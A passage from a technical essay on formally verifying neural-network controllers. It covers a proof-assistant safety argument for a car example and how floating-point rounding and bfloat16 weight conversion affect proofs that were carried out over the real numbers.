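The rest of the proof is algebra. Substituting the equations of motion gives the car's next position as the sum of c + 2s₁ − s₀, the change in the wind, the old sensor error, and −2 times the new sensor error. The car is therefore less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 3 from the centre of the road. The next sensor reading is then within 3.25, so the property applies again, and the same argument holds at every later step.

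Daggitt and colleagues proved this in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra. Their largest example is a medical device with continuous dynamics and a neural controller, which they proved in Rocq to be safe for all time. Each proof assumes the network's property, and Daggitt and colleagues leave checking the solver's proofs to future work. The same division of work would suit a learned certificate, with the solver proving the inequalities and the proof assistant supplying the Lyapunov or barrier theorem.

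### Real numbers in the proof, floating point on the device

All of these proofs treat the network as a function on the real numbers, but the device running it rounds after almost every operation. In single precision, adding 16,777,216, then 1, then −16,777,216 gives 0, while adding the two large numbers first gives 1. If this sum is the input to a ReLU neuron, the order of addition determines whether the neuron is on. George and colleagues note that graphics processors may change the order between runs. They also cite Jia and Rinard, who in 2020 used such numerical errors to refute robustness claims about verified networks.

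The gap between real and floating-point arithmetic usually doesn't affect the certificate. A Lyapunov function appears only in the proof and never runs on the device, so real arithmetic is the right way to define it. A safety filter that evaluates a barrier function during operation is an exception. The controller does run on the device, and we can treat its rounding error as a disturbance.

Suppose x′ = x³ + u and the controller should output u = −x, but the device outputs −x + e with |e| ≤ 10⁻⁶. V = |x| still falls wherever |x|(1 − x²) > 10⁻⁶, which includes every state with |x| from just above 10⁻⁶ to 0.9. The system is practically stable, but the proof no longer shows that x converges to exactly zero.

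This argument requires a proved bound on e. In single precision, a sum of n products wᵢxᵢ has an error of at most about 6n × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values, in any order of addition. For 64 products whose absolute values add up to 100, that is about 0.0004, and later layers can amplify it. TorchLean includes a model of single-precision arithmetic and a proof that, if no overflow occurs, the model's basic operations round as the standard requires. George and colleagues still have to assume that a particular processor or graphics card matches the model, and they support this assumption with tests where they have no proof.

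The device may also run different weights from the ones that were verified. Converting a network to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can change each weight by up to 0.4%, which is usually far more than the rounding error during a calculation. The simplest remedy is to convert the weights first and then verify the resulting controller.
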